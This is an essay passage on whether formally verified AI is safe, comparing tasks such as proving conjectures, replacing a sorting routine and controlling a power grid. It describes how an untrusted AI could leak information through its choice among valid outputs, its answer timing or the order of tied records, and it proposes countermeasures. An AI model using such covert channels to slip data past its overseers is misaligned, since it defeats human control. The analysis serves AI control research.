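With a default of 0.5, the controller may cut off the hospital and still provably cause no harm under this definition. If the engineers forget to include the factories, the proof permits an unnecessary blackout. The formula is short, but most of its meaning depends on the ratings, the default and the list of options. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point, and describe applying it in a complex world model as a challenge "to put it mildly".

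Proponents mostly reply by proposing a narrower specification than "no harm". Ammann would specify which states a particular system must avoid, such as an overheated power line. Another option is to let an untrusted controller run only while a simpler, trusted one could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier then only has to check a few steps ahead. Someone must still define "safety" for the trusted controller, but can use quantities that engineers already measure.

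Short periods also limit the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note, a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, the bound is 99% over ten steps but 37% over a thousand. It does not cover mistakes in the specification, so checking more often won't help if nobody specified that the hospital matters.

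Proponents also point out that people using other approaches to AI safety have to state their goals too, and that a formal specification can at least be inspected. That is an advantage when the specification is short enough for people to inspect properly.

The two sides agree more about particular tasks than their general claims suggest. Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, but recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. A critic commenting on Ammann's article complained that advocates talk about such closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about AI in general when asked why it is important.

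### Five questions about a task

Whether a formal check is enough therefore depends on the task. These questions help decide:

1. How long is the statement, counting every definition it needs?
2. Have other people already used and tested those definitions?
3. Did someone fix the statement before the search began?
4. If people accept a wrong output, will they notice, and can they undo the damage?
5. Can the output affect anything that the statement does not mention?

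The last question matters even when the statement is faithful, because an untrusted AI could choose among correct outputs for reasons of its own. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the *only* correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline. More generally, if $k$ different outputs would pass, the AI's choice can convey up to

$$\log_2(k+1)$$

bits of information, where the 1 stands for declining. With a unique solution, this is one bit. The provability oracle has the same limit even though a theorem can have many proofs, because people see only the verdict. (The time at which an answer arrives can also carry information, so people should release answers on a fixed schedule.)

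### Three tasks compared

The review times in this table are rough estimates for a small team, not measurements.

| | Famous conjecture in a public collection | Replacement sorting routine | Controller that must "cause no harm" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of statement | A few lines | A few lines, plus speed and memory limits | A world model and a definition of harm |
| Definitions | In Mathlib | Standard | Disputed |
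| Fixed before the search | Yes | Yes, if engineers write it first | Only in part, since people keep finding omissions |
| After a wrong acceptance | Withdraw the claim | Restore the old routine and repair any affected data | Possibly too late |
| Effects not mentioned | Few | Speed, memory use, order of ties | Potentially most of them |
| Review needed | A few hours | One to three days | No amount is clearly enough |

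For Goldbach's conjecture, someone who knows Lean and someone who knows number theory could check the formal statement in an hour or two, including a few small cases. They would spend the rest of the review compiling and auditing the proof. With those checks in place, there is little reason to limit the search for a proof. Published statements still need checking, because some in Formal Conjectures did not match the conjectures they were meant to express. Even for a famous problem like the Hodge conjecture, reviewing the underlying definitions could take weeks.

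Some mathematical results have practical effects. A proof that contained a fast method for factoring large numbers would fully satisfy the formal statement, but it would also let people break widely used encryption. If a proof could do this kind of harm, people should decide who may see it before they start the search.

When a routine sorts plain numbers, the full sorting specification permits only one result. But if it sorts customer records by age and ten customers are the same age, those ten may appear in any of $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders, so a malicious routine could hide about 21 bits of other data in the order it chooses. A more ordinary risk is that existing software relies on tied records staying in their original order. Requiring the routine to preserve that order makes the output unique again and removes both problems.

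The program's text and running time could still vary, so engineers should also limit what the routine can access. They could spend half a day on the specification and the remaining time running the old and new routines side by side on real data. If the new one is too slow or uses too much memory, they can switch back. Strong search is reasonable here as long as the routine is easy to replace and can't access the network or other files.

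More review of a grid controller's requirement to "cause no harm" would uncover more omissions, but nobody would know when to stop. Engineers could replace that requirement with narrower ones, such as keeping the frequency within set limits, never disconnecting a hospital, and handing over to a backup when measurements no longer match the model.

Reviewing even the narrower requirements would probably take months. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on three verified systems whose requirements were much clearer than "no harm". An unrestricted search would still be unwise, because the narrower requirements omit some things that people on the grid care about. It would be safer to search only among designs that engineers understand, then test the chosen controller in simulation and give it control for short periods.

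### What a conjectures-only rule would cost

Limiting strong search to conjectures with short, reviewed statements would sacrifice most of what makes powerful AI useful. Even in mathematics, people would lose its help with new definitions and questions, because an AI that proposes the statement also chooses its own target. A commenter on Ammann's article asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of tasks where people can formally verify that a solution is correct and unique. There seems to be no published estimate, but famous conjectures alone must make up a tiny fraction.

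Allowing tasks like the sorting routine would recover a valuable part of the loss. File readers, compiler stages and cryptographic libraries often have fairly short specifications, and people can test and replace them. These tasks still need care. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, but a thief could log in with a stolen password without violating that specification.

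Much of the remaining work has no adequate specification. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a household robot that must ensure no harm comes to humans, and a medical agent that must diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. Hatfield-Dodds expects general AI to do better than explicitly written software on many such tasks, so developers who ignored the rule would have an advantage. Hatfield-Dodds also warns that restricting AI to making tools would not last, because someone could repeatedly ask a tool which action is best and have a robot carry out each answer.
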